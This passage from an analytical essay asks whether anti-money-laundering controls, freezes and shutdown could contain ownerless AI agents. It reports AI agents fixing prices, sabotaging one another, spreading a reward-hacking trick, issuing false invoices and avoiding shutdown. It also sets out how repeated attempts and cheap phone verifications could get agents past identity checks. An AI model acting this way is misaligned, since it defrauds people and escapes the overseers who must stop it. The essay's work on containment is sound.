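Some helpers are less useful to the police than the argument assumes. North Koreans who recruit helpers usually pretend to be someone else, such as Chinese nationals who need a temporary presence in the United States, and the FBI says they look for Americans with money problems. A helper who believed such a story could tell investigators little about who was behind it. The same would be true of someone who collected post for an agent without knowing it was software. This matters less for containment than for prosecution, because a helper can close an account without knowing whose money is in it.

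A helper's name can also stay in use after the helper has stopped cooperating. Gerut reports that in 2024 Michael Barnhart, an investigator at the security company DTEX, and his partners set a trap by advertising jobs at a front company. They became suspicious of an applicant and told him to come in for an identity check, which they expected to expose him. A young man who was not the person they had interviewed by video arrived with a genuine government ID and passed the check.

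Two years later, one of Barnhart's colleagues found the same name on the board of a front company for North Korean workers. The young man told Gerut that someone had stolen his identity and that he had discovered ten jobs linked to it. As far as Barnhart knows, the authorities have taken no action against him. Whether or not his account is true, arresting or frightening him would not reliably have stopped the use of his name.

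A helper's location also matters. Greig's *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (2026) reports that the US Treasury sanctioned two Russians for allegedly laundering about $3.5 million each in cryptocurrency for a North Korean company. Sanctions can cut them off from American banks, but American police are unlikely to arrest them in Russia. An agent that hires people online could choose helpers in countries that do not cooperate with the police, but those helpers could not do tasks that require someone on site, such as collecting a laptop in Texas.

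An agent cannot personally frighten a helper who steals from it, but it might pay someone else to do so. The FBI says North Koreans have hired people in the United States to go to the homes of laptop farm operators and intimidate them. Hiring someone to make threats would solve part of an agent's problem of trust, but it would add another helper who could be caught.

Agents may not do as well as the North Koreans, for two reasons. A government with years of practice runs the North Korean scheme, and its workers have salaries to share. The drug-selling agent that Qu and colleagues imagine would first need money to pay the people it recruits as distributors, and it might receive some of its income in banknotes that somebody would have to deposit.

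However, the threat of arrest might not work on people who help an honest agent. Knoot and Prince went to prison because they had deceived employers, but someone who collects letters for an agent that sells real translations may have committed no crime. Lending the agent a bank account is riskier, because the helper would probably have to mislead the bank about whose money it was.

### What in-person checks would add

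Cash reports, border searches and physical surveillance are much less effective against an AI agent, unless it employs people who handle cash. Police can still arrest the people who help it. Checks on electronic payments remain just as effective, because they don't depend on the launderer being physically present.

Restoring in-person steps would strengthen the identity check most. There is some evidence that criminals find bank visits inconvenient. The Justice Department notes that Didenko gave his clients access to the American financial system through money transmitters, so they didn't have to open a bank account in person. Finding 871 people to walk into a branch would be harder than managing 871 identities on a computer.

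In-person steps would also make repeated attempts harder, because a human helper has only one face, while a model can generate new ones for almost nothing. One of the HKMA's case studies describes a digital bank that uses a watch list of faces to look for money mules when they open accounts. Such a list is of little use against faces that never appear twice. It would work much better if every applicant had to appear in person, since a mule caught at one bank could not easily try the next.

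The cost alone might stop a poor agent from hiring someone to visit a bank branch. The agent in Poland earned 1.11 USDC in a month, so a helper who charged $50 for one visit would have cost it nearly four years' income at that rate.

Barnhart's trap shows the limit of such checks. The clerk confirmed that a real person matched a real document, but not that this person would do the job. A bank that meets a mule in a branch would make the same mistake unless it also found out where the money came from and who gave the orders. Several governments acknowledged this problem in a July joint alert published by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026). They recommend in-person interviews, but also warn that the workers increasingly send proxies to meet clients and win their trust.

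Requiring branch visits would mostly burden honest customers. Suppose a bank opens 100,000 accounts remotely each year, ten of them for ownerless agents, and a branch visit takes two hours including travel. If the bank required a visit for every account, its customers would spend 200,000 hours a year on visits. If half the agents hired somebody to go for them, the requirement would stop five agents a year, or one for every 40,000 hours spent.

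Now suppose the bank asks only the most suspicious 1% of applicants to come in, and this group includes eight of the ten agents. If half of those eight hire somebody to go, the bank stops four agents and takes up 2,000 hours of its customers' time, or 500 hours per agent stopped. The numbers are invented, but when agents are rare, universal visits will take up a lot of customers' time for each agent stopped. Selective visits take up much less if the bank can tell which applicants are risky. It may not be able to, since banks in the experiments with shell companies hardly distinguished between risky and safe customers.

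The burden would also fall unevenly. The two-hour figure is a guess for someone who lives in a city, and a visit could take a day for someone in a remote village. A compulsory visit might leave people who are disabled or look after relatives without an account. The Paypers' *FATF updates guidance on financial inclusion and AML measures* (2025) reports that FATF changed its standards that year to encourage countries to bring more people into the financial system and to keep AML controls proportionate to the risk. Requiring everyone to visit a branch would be hard to reconcile with those changes.

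A bank could require a physical presence more cheaply by posting a code to the customer's address. Most customers would only have to wait a few days, but an agent would need somebody to open the letter. Such help is probably not very expensive, since Knoot received $15,100 for 13 months. Qu and colleagues suggest using online tests that distinguish humans from machines, such as CAPTCHAs, or requiring a human to take part in sensitive steps. CAPTCHAs are cheap, but current models can solve many of them.

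None of these steps would affect an agent that only earns and spends cryptocurrency. The North Korean workers had to find people to convert theirs because their government wanted money it could use elsewhere. A crypto exchange could require an in-person visit before converting an agent's money, but this agent would never need to convert any.

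## No fear of prison

Police look for a launderer's face or address mainly because it leads to somebody they can imprison. The threat of prison deters some people from laundering money, a prison sentence stops those who serve it, and the offer of a shorter sentence persuades some launderers to inform on others. An AI agent cannot be imprisoned, so anti-money-laundering controls may be much weaker against it.

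Deterrence works best on people with a lot to lose. Levi and Reuter suggest that even a modest risk of punishment may keep many financial professionals out of laundering, because they could also lose their jobs and licences. After American prosecutors charged the Bank of Boston with failing to report suspicious patterns of cash deposits, many other banks volunteered that they had broken the reporting rules too. An AI agent with no owner has no licence or career to lose, and no court can imprison it.

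Losing prison's ability to incapacitate launderers may matter less than losing its deterrent effect. Levi and Reuter doubt that jailing a few hundred launderers would do much to reduce the supply of people with the necessary skills, though it might raise the price they charge. Shutting down an agent's computer would also incapacitate it as well as prison incapacitates a person.

Informing is harder to compare. An agent has no use for a lighter sentence, but investigators who seize its server may not need a bargain. TRM Labs' *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime* lists server logs and cloud records among the evidence that can show who controlled an agent. A human accomplice can stay silent for years, whereas an agent's instructions and payment history may be sitting in a file. (They may also be encrypted, or gone by the time the police arrive.)

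### A model of the launderer's choice

Economists have a simple way to work out how much the threat of punishment matters. Nazzari and Jofre (2024), in *Are we looking from the right angle*, trace it to Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime, which led several economists to model launderers as rational people who maximise their expected utility. One such model comes from the Italian economist Donato Masciandaro. As Haak (2025), in *To Launder or Not to Launder*, restates it, the launderer's expected utility is:

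E[U] = (1 − p)(bM − cM) + p(−cM − fM²)

Here M is the amount of money laundered, b is the benefit of each clean dollar, c is the cost of laundering a dollar, p is the probability of conviction and f is the severity of the punishment. A launderer who escapes conviction gets the benefit of the clean money minus the cost of laundering it. A convicted launderer loses both the money and the cost of laundering it, and suffers a punishment that grows with the square of the amount.

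Setting the derivative with respect to M to zero gives the best amount to launder:

M* = ((1 − p)b − c) / (2pf)

Suppose M is in thousands of dollars, and b = 1, c = 0.2, p = 0.05 and f = 0.01. Then M* = 0.75 / 0.001 = 750, so the launderer does best by laundering $750,000. The punishment for that amount is 0.01 × 750², or 5,625, so a conviction is as bad as losing another $5.6 million.

If f = 0, the squared term disappears and each extra dollar is worth (1 − p)b − c, however many came before it. The launderer should then launder everything as long as this value is positive, which with these numbers means p is below 0.8. The table shows what somebody with $1 million should do.

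| Chance of conviction | Best amount with punishment | Best amount without punishment | Expected gain per dollar without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1 million | $1 million | 79.5 cents |
| 5% | $750,000 | $1 million | 75 cents |
| 10% | $350,000 | $1 million | 70 cents |
| 50% | $30,000 | $1 million | 30 cents |
| 85% | nothing | nothing | −5 cents |

When launderers face punishment, raising the chance of conviction, p, from 5% to 10% cuts laundering by more than half. Without punishment, the same increase doesn't change the amount laundered, so controls have to rely on detection alone, which must succeed more than four times in five. Nobody will convict an agent, so for agents we should read p as the chance of losing the money.

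The 80% threshold depends on the cost of laundering. *Money laundering and corruption* (Barone, Masciandaro and Schneider, 2019) cites estimates that this cost is often 5% to 10% of the sum. At 10%, the threshold rises to 90%.

The model exaggerates punishment by letting it grow with the square of the amount, without limit, when a prison sentence cannot last longer than a life. People may also not calculate the way the model assumes. *Cleaning mafia cash* (Nazzari and Riccardi, 2024) found that convicted offenders in Italy preferred to launder money in or near Italy, seldom used more than one method at a time, and bought property and vehicles more often than financial assets. It concludes that launderers do not act as firms or households do. AI agents might fit the model better, but they have also made poor decisions, such as ordering 3,000 rubber gloves for a café, so it is not obvious that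 they are rational maximisers either.

### Undeterred is not the same as uncontained

The model shows whether laundering is worth trying, but containment depends on whether the agent can still cover its expenses afterwards. Suppose an agent takes in $100 a day and spends $90 to run. If it pays 5% to move its money and loses another 6% to freezes, it keeps $89 and slowly goes bankrupt. According to the model, it should still launder every dollar, because keeping 89 cents is better than keeping nothing. Controls that would never deter this agent can therefore contain it, although a more profitable agent would survive the same losses.

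An agent may also have no need to launder. Haak adds a term to the model, d, for the value of a dirty dollar that the offender spends without laundering. The higher d is, the less people launder, and stricter AML policy makes them spend more dirty money directly instead of giving up crime. When we add d to the example without punishment, laundering is worthwhile only if (1 − p)b − c is greater than d. With d = 0.6, a 20% chance of losing the money is enough to make direct spending the better choice.

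That would look like a success in the laundering statistics, but the agent would still be buying computing power with stolen money. For an agent whose suppliers accept stablecoins without checking their customers, d is close to b, and the threat of punishment for laundering would not matter even if the agent feared it. Customer checks by cloud and model companies reduce d, so they may be more effective here than heavier penalties.

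An agent with no fear of prison could also be easier to catch. *The Risk Based Approach in the New European Anti-Money Laundering Legislation* (Dalla Pellegrina and Masciandaro, 2008) defines laundering as turning potential purchasing power into actual purchasing power while minimising the risk of incrimination. An agent that cannot go to prison has less reason to minimise that risk. It might hide its money only enough to keep it, and leave evidence that a person afraid of prison would have destroyed.

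### How much was the threat of prison doing?

If prison hardly deters human launderers, an agent gains little from being immune to it. The annual risk of conviction for an American launderer was probably below 5%, and other countries prosecuted less. Levi and Reuter report only 54 money laundering convictions in England and Wales in 2004. Ferwerda finds in *The money laundering market* that demand for laundering is relatively inelastic, meaning that criminals keep buying it when it becomes more expensive or risky.

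But even a low risk of conviction can deter launderers. In the table, a 5% chance of conviction keeps a quarter of the money out of the system because the punishment is so severe, while a 0.5% chance keeps out none. The estimate of "below 5%" is consistent with a risk near either figure, so we can't tell from it whether the fear of prison matters a little or a lot.

*Money Laundering and its Regulation* (2015) compares nearly 100 countries and finds less laundering where the rules are stricter, particularly where they criminalise the activities that feed laundering and require more disclosure. This is some evidence that tougher rules work, but countries with strict rules probably differ from the others in many ways, and the study has to rely on proxies for laundering. An AI agent can ignore criminal penalties but not disclosure requirements, and the effects of the two are hard to separate.

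Data on launderers omits the people whom prison deters most effectively. These are probably people like the accountant who declines a client's odd request and never mentions it. If software can do the accountant's part, a criminal can get the same skill without facing that reluctance, and a real deterrent would be lost.

An agent's lack of fear of prison could also make laundering cheaper. Levi and Reuter argue that professional launderers face hardly any costs except those that law enforcement creates, so their fee is mostly compensation for the risk of prison and seizure. In their example, a drug dealer with $10 million in annual revenue has to pay a launderer 10%, so he raises his prices and his customers buy less. An agent doesn't need compensation for the risk of prison, so laundering fees would raise drug prices less and reduce sales less. However, offenders who launder their own money,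 as the wholesaler does, pay no fee that an agent could reduce.

### The people who can still go to prison

A criminal who launders money through an agent still fears prison, even though the agent does not. For this kind of agent, f in the model is the owner's punishment, which is the same whether he moves the money himself or tells software to do it. TRM Labs argues that responsibility can fall on whoever developed the agent, operated it, profited from it or knowingly provided its infrastructure. Prosecutors have to prove the same elements of the offence, but with different evidence. For example, they might show that somebody set up a system that predictably moved criminal money, or kept the power to override it.

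Two things could still weaken the owner's fear of prison. First, *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (Marino and Juels, 2025) cites research suggesting that people are more willing to act unethically through an agent. Second, many criminal laws depend on intent, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that concepts such as intent do not apply straightforwardly to AI systems. An owner who told a delegated agent only to maximise his returns can say, perhaps truthfully, that he never meant it to touch stolen money.

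Some supposedly autonomous agents are under more human control than their marketing implies. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence of Autonomous On-Chain Trading* reports on research covering more than 1,900 crypto projects. Most of the platforms showed no clear evidence that an agent was executing trades by itself, even though their tokens had a combined value of more than $3 billion. If a human is making the trades, the usual threats, such as prison, still apply to that person.

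Bankers also risk punishment, whoever their customers are, but their incentive to report suspicious transactions depends partly on prosecutions. In the system Dalla Pellegrina and Masciandaro describe, a bank is fined if it fails to report a transaction that prosecutors later treat as money laundering, but not if it reports an innocent one. If an ownerless agent moves the money and there is nobody to prosecute, the bank's failure to report may never be discovered. The bank still has some incentive to report, because regulators can punish it for weak controls in general.

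The same fines encourage banks to report too much. In the second half of 2007, Italian firms filed 5,647 reports of suspicious transactions, but only 123, about 2%, proved useful to the country's anti-mafia investigators. A bank worried about agents could protect itself from fines by reporting all of them, but this wouldn't stop any payments.

Fear of prison also works on the human helpers an agent may need, though less well on those who have broken no law. Money might persuade those helpers to report the agent. A FREE policy brief on money laundering proposes rewarding whistleblowers whose information enables the authorities to seize assets, and notes that this does not depend on the rest of the AML system working. A nominee who earns $50 a month from an agent might report it for $500. But the reward would have to come from the seized assets or public funds, and a poor agent has few assets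 to seize.

### Agents that obey the law

Most people do not launder money even when they could get away with it. Perhaps developers could build the same restraint into agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues that advanced AI agents should have a general duty to obey the law, and that developers should design them to refuse illegal actions even when these would benefit their owners.

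O'Keefe and colleagues base this on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. It assumes that a human agent has an independent duty to obey the law and is responsible for breaking it. An employer who wants his bookkeeper to hide drug money must therefore find one willing to take the risk. If he can replace the bookkeeper with software that has no such duty, he can still benefit from the crime without relying on a person who might refuse.

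A reliably law-following agent would be easier to control than a human. It would refuse to launder the wholesaler's money, answer a bank's questions truthfully and obey a court order to stop spending. If it had no owner, it would admit this to the bank, and the bank would turn it away. In the model, a law-following agent behaves as if f were very large, and p hardly matters.

However, an agent can obey the law and still be uncontained if it earns lawful income in a stablecoin wallet and no law requires it to stop. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* makes the more general point that some actions are harmless when humans take them but could be harmful when AI systems take them at superhuman speed or on a much larger scale, and that laws written for people may not cover these. Lawmakers would need to decide what an agent without an owner must do, a question that doesn't arise for humans.

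The bigger problem is that criminals can choose their software. If one model refuses to launder money, they will look for another or retrain one that anybody can download. Training is probably most useful for delegated agents, whose owners mostly want them to stay within the law, and for ownerless agents that started out as delegated ones. Qwen's false invoices show that training can fail for these agents too, even without a criminal owner.

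### Giving an agent something to lose

Perhaps an agent with nothing to lose should be given something to lose. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue for this in the *Virginia Law Review* (2026), though they are concerned with much larger conflicts than money laundering. They think humans and powerful AI systems could each have a dominant strategy of disabling or destroying the other, even though the conflict would harm both. They propose giving AI systems some of the private rights that companies have: to make contracts, hold property and sue.

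An article on the legal site Lawfare argues that threatening AI systems with punishment would not work. An AI system that already expects humans to turn it off expects the worst they can do, so a further threat gives it no reason to behave. The article also rejects simply giving AI systems basic protections, such as a right not to be turned off. *The case for AI property rights*, by guive, argues that an AI system with wages and property has a stake in the legal framework that protects them, while one without legal standing has nothing to lose.

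The threat of shutdown can influence an agent even if it feels no fear. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps running, so a capable agent may avoid shutdown for the same reason that it acquires money. But the threat can deter theft only if the authorities leave honest agents alone, and they might want to shut down all ownerless agents. If they did, an agent that earned money by translating would face the same penalty as one that stole, so the threat would give it no reason to stay honest. A government will therefore find it hard to use shutdown both to contain all ownerless agents and to make them behave.

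Property has a similar drawback, and deterring anyone takes a surprising amount of it. Suppose an agent can launder $1,000 on the terms in the table, with a 5% chance of getting caught and an expected gain of $750. If it also loses its savings when caught, those savings must exceed $15,000 to make laundering a bad bet. At a 50% chance of getting caught, the threshold falls to $600. The agent in Poland began with 21.50 USDC, and the risk of losing that amount would deter it from almost nothing.

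An agent with $15,000 in savings, however, could pay for that $10-a-day server for about four years. Savings large enough to make an agent careful would also keep it running for a long time. That could be acceptable to Salib and Goldstein, who want AI systems and humans to trade peacefully. But a regulator trying to contain agents would be letting them keep the money that its controls are meant to deny them.

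### Can anybody switch it off?

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al.), a June 2026 survey by blockchain researchers, discusses "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down and which may also control cryptocurrency wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Somebody could build one deliberately, or an ordinary agent could escape its restrictions and copy itself.

According to the survey, agents cannot yet copy themselves onto outside infrastructure, mainly because of identity checks. But the survey relies on the first RepliBench results, and models have since done much better on that benchmark. Still, nobody has shown that an agent can copy itself in the real world and then pay for all the copies.

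"Unstoppable" is also a strong word for a system that depends on so many suppliers. Marino and Juels describe services that run an agent's program on decentralised networks of machines, where no single company can shut it down. But if the agent's language model runs on a company's servers, that company can still cut off access to the model, leaving the agent unable to decide how to use its wallet.

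The legal position is less clear than the technical one. Since 2013, American rules have treated businesses that exchange or issue cryptocurrency as money transmitters, but not people who merely use it. An agent that pays others directly from its own wallet looks like a user. In 2019, FinCEN decided that services that mix customers' coins to hide their origin were money transmitters, and prosecutors later brought a case over the mixing service Tornado Cash. Allen and colleagues say that the case depended on whether somebody was keeping a service going, and not just on who had written the code. They point out that it is unclear whom such enforcement would reach if no human directs an agent's transactions.

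### Freezing cryptocurrency

Money may be easier to stop than the agent. Marino and Juels emphasise the opposite. They argue that blockchains remove the controls banks provide, because generally nobody can freeze an account, halt a payment or reverse one. Addresses are not tied to real names, so investigators may not know which agent caused a harm, or whether an agent caused it at all. A program stored on a blockchain can keep collecting money after the agent that created it has stopped.

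But Marino and Juels acknowledge two important gaps. Exchanges and other companies that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money can identify customers and hold their funds, and the issuer of a stablecoin can block an address from using its tokens. Allen and colleagues confirm that Circle, the issuer of USDC, and Tether, the issuer of the other leading dollar stablecoin, freeze tokens when sanctions authorities ask.

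The second gap is especially relevant to agents because almost all payments through x402 are in USDC. No bank controls a self-custodied wallet, but Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze the USDC in it. Circle can do this without identifying or arresting anyone, and it works the same way on an agent as on a person. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could freeze them, but an agent holding them would have to convert them before it could pay most of the businesses that currently sell to agents.

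So agents may be more exposed to freezing than human criminals who use cryptocurrency, at least while USDC remains the usual way to pay them. But there are good reasons not to rely too much on freezing. Marino and Juels note that stablecoins are still popular with money launderers despite the issuers' powers, and that some exchanges and issuers enforce their rules poorly or operate where there are few rules. An issuer also needs a reason to freeze funds. An ownerless agent that sells translations is on no sanctions list, and Circle might not want to freeze a customer's money just because nobody can identify the customer.

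Issuers could instead limit payments before anything goes wrong. Marino and Juels suggest that a stablecoin company might require proof of human approval for unusual transactions. Allen and colleagues propose spending caps, limits on how many payments an agent can make in a given time, and circuit breakers that suspend its permissions when its spending suddenly changes. They argue that such limits are necessary because an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done damage. The limits would bind an ownerless agent if they were built into the token or the network, but if they were built only into the agent's own wallet software, they would mostly restrain agents whose owners had chosen to be careful.

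Blockchain payments are hard to reverse, which also hurts agents. An agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to tip somebody $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000 instead. Another, AIxbt, lost about $100,000 when an attacker tricked it into making a transfer. A bank might have reversed either payment. An ownerless agent that loses its money this way has nobody to turn to for help. So far, agents may have lost more to mistakes and theft than to the authorities.

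### The Bybit theft

Launderers whose government protects them are the closest human equivalent to an agent without fear of prison. The largest case is the theft of $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, which the FBI attributed to North Korea. The people who moved the money could expect their government to reward them, and American police had little chance of arresting them.

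Two months later, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, announced that 68.6% of the money was still traceable, 27.6% had "gone dark" and 3.8%, about $56 million, had been frozen. These are Bybit's own figures from a single point in time, so the final result may be better or worse.

The 3.8% rate is higher than most of the interception rates for ordinary criminals. It is nearly twice Europol's figure for assets seized or frozen in the EU, and about twenty times the global estimate of 0.2%. If fear of prison made launderers' money easier to take, we would expect the rate for this theft to be lower than theirs. More likely, the authorities intercept so little from ordinary launderers because they never learn that most of the money exists. This theft was public knowledge within hours, and anyone could watch the stolen coins move.

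Although 68.6% of the money was traceable, tracing helps contain money stolen by thieves whom nobody can arrest only if a company along the way agrees to freeze it or refuses to accept it. By this standard, the controls had stopped less than 4% of the money after two months. TRM Labs says that how quickly the thieves moved the funds materially affected how much investigators could recover.

An agent would be easier to stop than the Bybit thieves in some ways and harder in others. If the agent were paid in USDC, the issuer could freeze its money, whereas most of the Bybit money was in ether, which has no issuer. The thieves also had skilled staff and a government that could absorb heavy losses, and a small agent has neither. But investigators around the world were looking for the Bybit money, and a translation agent with $200 in its wallet would probably not attract even one.

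## Many agents acting in parallel

A translation agent with $200 in its wallet is hardly worth an investigator's time, but a thousand copies of it would hold $200,000. Copying software is much easier than recruiting people, so controls that stop nearly every agent might still fail if there are enough agents.

Scale, which means making many attempts, is a separate advantage from parallelism, which means making them at the same time under one plan. One patient person can achieve scale, for example by writing to 500 company formation agents over a year. A bank that gets 500 bad applications over a year can spot a weakness after the tenth and fix it. If all 500 arrive in one afternoon, the bank has no time to do this, although the rush is easier to notice.

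### What copying saves

Human criminals can act in parallel too, but their helpers want a commission. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023), a test of transaction monitoring for central banks, simulated laundering schemes in which the money shrinks at each layer of accounts because the launderer pays the mules. If the mules took a tenth at each layer, roughly the share that North Korea's American helpers took, three layers would leave 73% of the money. Helpers can also steal the money or inform on one another.

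A copy of an agent needs no commission, but it costs money to run. Each of the seven agents in the invoice experiment cost about $133 a day in inference, whereas Matthew Knoot earned about $38 a day for hosting laptops. For now, a human helper may well be cheaper. Lower model prices could reverse this, and a copy that only holds an account might cost less because it could sit idle most of the time.

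Copies with the same goal have little reason to cheat one another, and even competing copies can cooperate. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents sold the same product and each tried to maximise its own profit. They began fixing prices almost immediately when they could talk in private, and they still matched each other's prices when they could not. Conflicting instructions had the opposite effect. When Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program in three different languages, they sabotaged each other's work and disabled each other's accounts. (One of the newest models, Mythos 5, reached a truce in 98% of runs.)

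Agents that are copies of one another may still inform on each other. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove. One agent found a flaw in the grader, and the trick spread through their shared library in 27 minutes, but about a quarter of the agents began auditing, boycotting or filing complaints. By contrast, when a group of OpenAI agents carried out a cyberattack together, Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop it (*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*). Investigators therefore can't rely on agents to inform, but by seizing one copy they may learn how all the others work, which few human informers could tell them.

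Copying also does nothing to supply human faces, so the advantage is greatest where software can open an account by itself.

### Repeated attempts

The case against the controls is simple. If a control refuses a share r of all attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that N attempts all fail is r multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − r^N

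With r = 0.99 and N = 500, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 99.3%, and on average five succeed. The table shows the result for other values of r and N.

| Refusal rate | Chance of a success in 20 attempts | Chance of a success in 500 attempts | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | almost 100% | 10 |
| 99% | 18% | 99.3% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 2% | 39% | 1,000 |

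In the field experiments, the company formation agents that replied either turned applicants away or demanded ID about three times in four. Even the check in the first row is stricter than that. By this reasoning, no realistic identity check would keep out a large group of AI agents for long.

The last column is more encouraging, because every failed attempt costs money. If an attempt costs $1, a success costs $10 on average at a refusal rate of 90% and $1,000 at 99.9%. A wealthy criminal could easily pay either amount, but an agent that barely breaks even could not. The strength of the control therefore depends on both the refusal rate and the price of an attempt.

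### The price of a fake account

There is a public price for one small part of an attempt. Many online platforms send a code by text message to check that a new user has a working phone number, and vendors sell ways to pass this check in bulk. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks their prices and stock for more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for the year to July 2025:

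| Country | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

Verifications seem to be plentiful, since vendors keep millions available for the US and the UK, but their quality varies by provider. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider (r = 79%) and more than 90% of the time with another (r < 10%).

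At the American price, 500 attempts cost $130. But these prices are for text-message codes, which show only that somebody controls a phone number. COTSI's *Methodology* covers online banks and crypto exchanges, but these usually ask for identity documents too. The index therefore gives a minimum price for an attempt to open a bank account, and the true price could be many times higher.

The evidence on synthetic identities concerns a later check and is worse for the banks. If ID Analytics' estimate was right, traditional fraud models rejected only 5% to 15% of likely synthetic applicants. Most would therefore pass on the first attempt and would not need 500.

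The differences between countries suggest that governments can raise the price. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. At the Japanese price, 500 attempts would cost about $2,500. However, a national rule may only shift the trade to numbers from other countries. After Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, vendors suspended verifications with Russian numbers, but vendors based in Russia kept selling foreign numbers. Such a rule would therefore help a bank that accepts only local numbers more than a platform that accepts numbers from any country.

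### Copies that succeed or fail together

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts by copies of one agent probably are not. Suppose 500 copies send a bank the same kind of application, and the bank refuses 99% of all applications. Each application may have a separate 1% chance, as the formula assumes. Or the bank may always accept 1% of the kinds of application and always reject the rest. All 500 copies would then succeed or fail together, and the chance of at least one success would be 1% instead of 99.3%.

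The average number of successes is five in both cases, but if the copies are identical, usually none succeed and, rarely, 500 do. Correlation therefore makes control failures less frequent but much more severe.

Real agents are somewhere between these extremes, and are probably more alike than people are. Anthropic describes its agents as "low variance". When 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. When Anthropic asked agents to write short stories without suggesting a subject, several in different runs chose the same title. In another test, agents sent 2.4 million job requests to a shared system with limited capacity, which accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on its models, but it still expects them to be more alike than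 people.

Agents can also become more alike by watching each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests of their code was faulty, and they could pass it only with a trick their instructions forbade. Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had passed, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

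Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. If the agents had acted independently, the two figures would have been about the same.

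This is good evidence of correlation, but not of a general tendency to break rules. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in the networks at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. A faulty programming test is also very different from a bank's identity check.

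If one copy found a way past a bank's controls, the others might adopt it quickly, and a group of honest agents could turn dishonest within days. But agents may also copy methods that do not work. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, went on to cheat. Agents that did the same with a bank would make many attempts that the bank had already learned to recognise.

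### One detection, a thousand accounts

Copies also tend to share internet addresses, suppliers and money, so catching one can expose the rest. According to the University of Cambridge, some platforms block an internet address after a failed registration, which makes the next attempt from that address harder. Anderson notes that agents in one set of safety tests used accounts that other agents had created. Agents working under one plan can also leave public traces. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that outside researchers found 18,000 posts on a German message board, which agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had used to communicate during a task.

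Such links can make a seemingly weak control effective. Suppose a bank has a 0.1% chance of detecting each of 1,000 accounts every month. If nothing links the accounts, the bank finds about one a month, and about 988 are still open after a year. But if detecting one reveals them all, the group survives a month only if the bank misses every account, which has a 0.999^1000, or 37%, chance of happening. The group then lasts about 1.6 months on average, and its chance of lasting six months is about 0.25%.

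The bank is equally good at judging individual accounts in both cases. An unlinked account lasts 1,000 months on average, more than 80 years, but linking shortens this by a factor of about 600. Linking also removes the protection of having many accounts, because a larger group gives the bank more chances to find the first one. A group of ten linked accounts would last about 100 months on average.

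Most links will expose only some of the group's accounts. If each detection exposes a tenth of the remaining accounts, the bank closes about 100 agents' accounts in the first month, but progress then slows because fewer accounts remain to be detected and lead to others. Closing half of them would take about ten months. That is much better than closing 1% in a year, but it leaves hundreds of accounts open for a long time.

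Banks already find groups this way. In one HKMA case study, a digital bank connected more than 200 accounts to suspected syndicates because different customers' pictures shared suspicious background details. The bank also found the same unknown person in several account holders' facial recognition records, which suggested that one controller was managing all their accounts. Identities that one model generated might also resemble each other, as the short-story titles did.

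A shared wallet can also link copies. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements: each copy has its own wallet, all of them share one, or each has its own and sends part of its surplus to a shared one. They expect the two arrangements with a shared wallet to appear first, because these let the developer profit. Whoever can freeze a shared wallet can stop many copies at once. A company's fleet of delegated agents that spends from one card is just as easy to stop.

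### Looking across banks

A bank can link only the accounts it has data on, and copies of an agent may hold accounts at many banks. Project Aurora, run by the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, tested the effect of combining banks' data. It simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses that used 29 financial institutions in six countries, and added laundering schemes that moved money through several layers of accounts or split it into small deposits. Fixed rules applied at one institution at a time caught at most 25% of the launderers. Machine learning models also limited to one institution's data caught more than twice as many, and the best model caught about 80% when given payment data from all six countries.

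Most of the models that learned from known cases also produced fewer false alarms than the fixed rules, about 40% fewer at a single institution and about 75% fewer with a national view.

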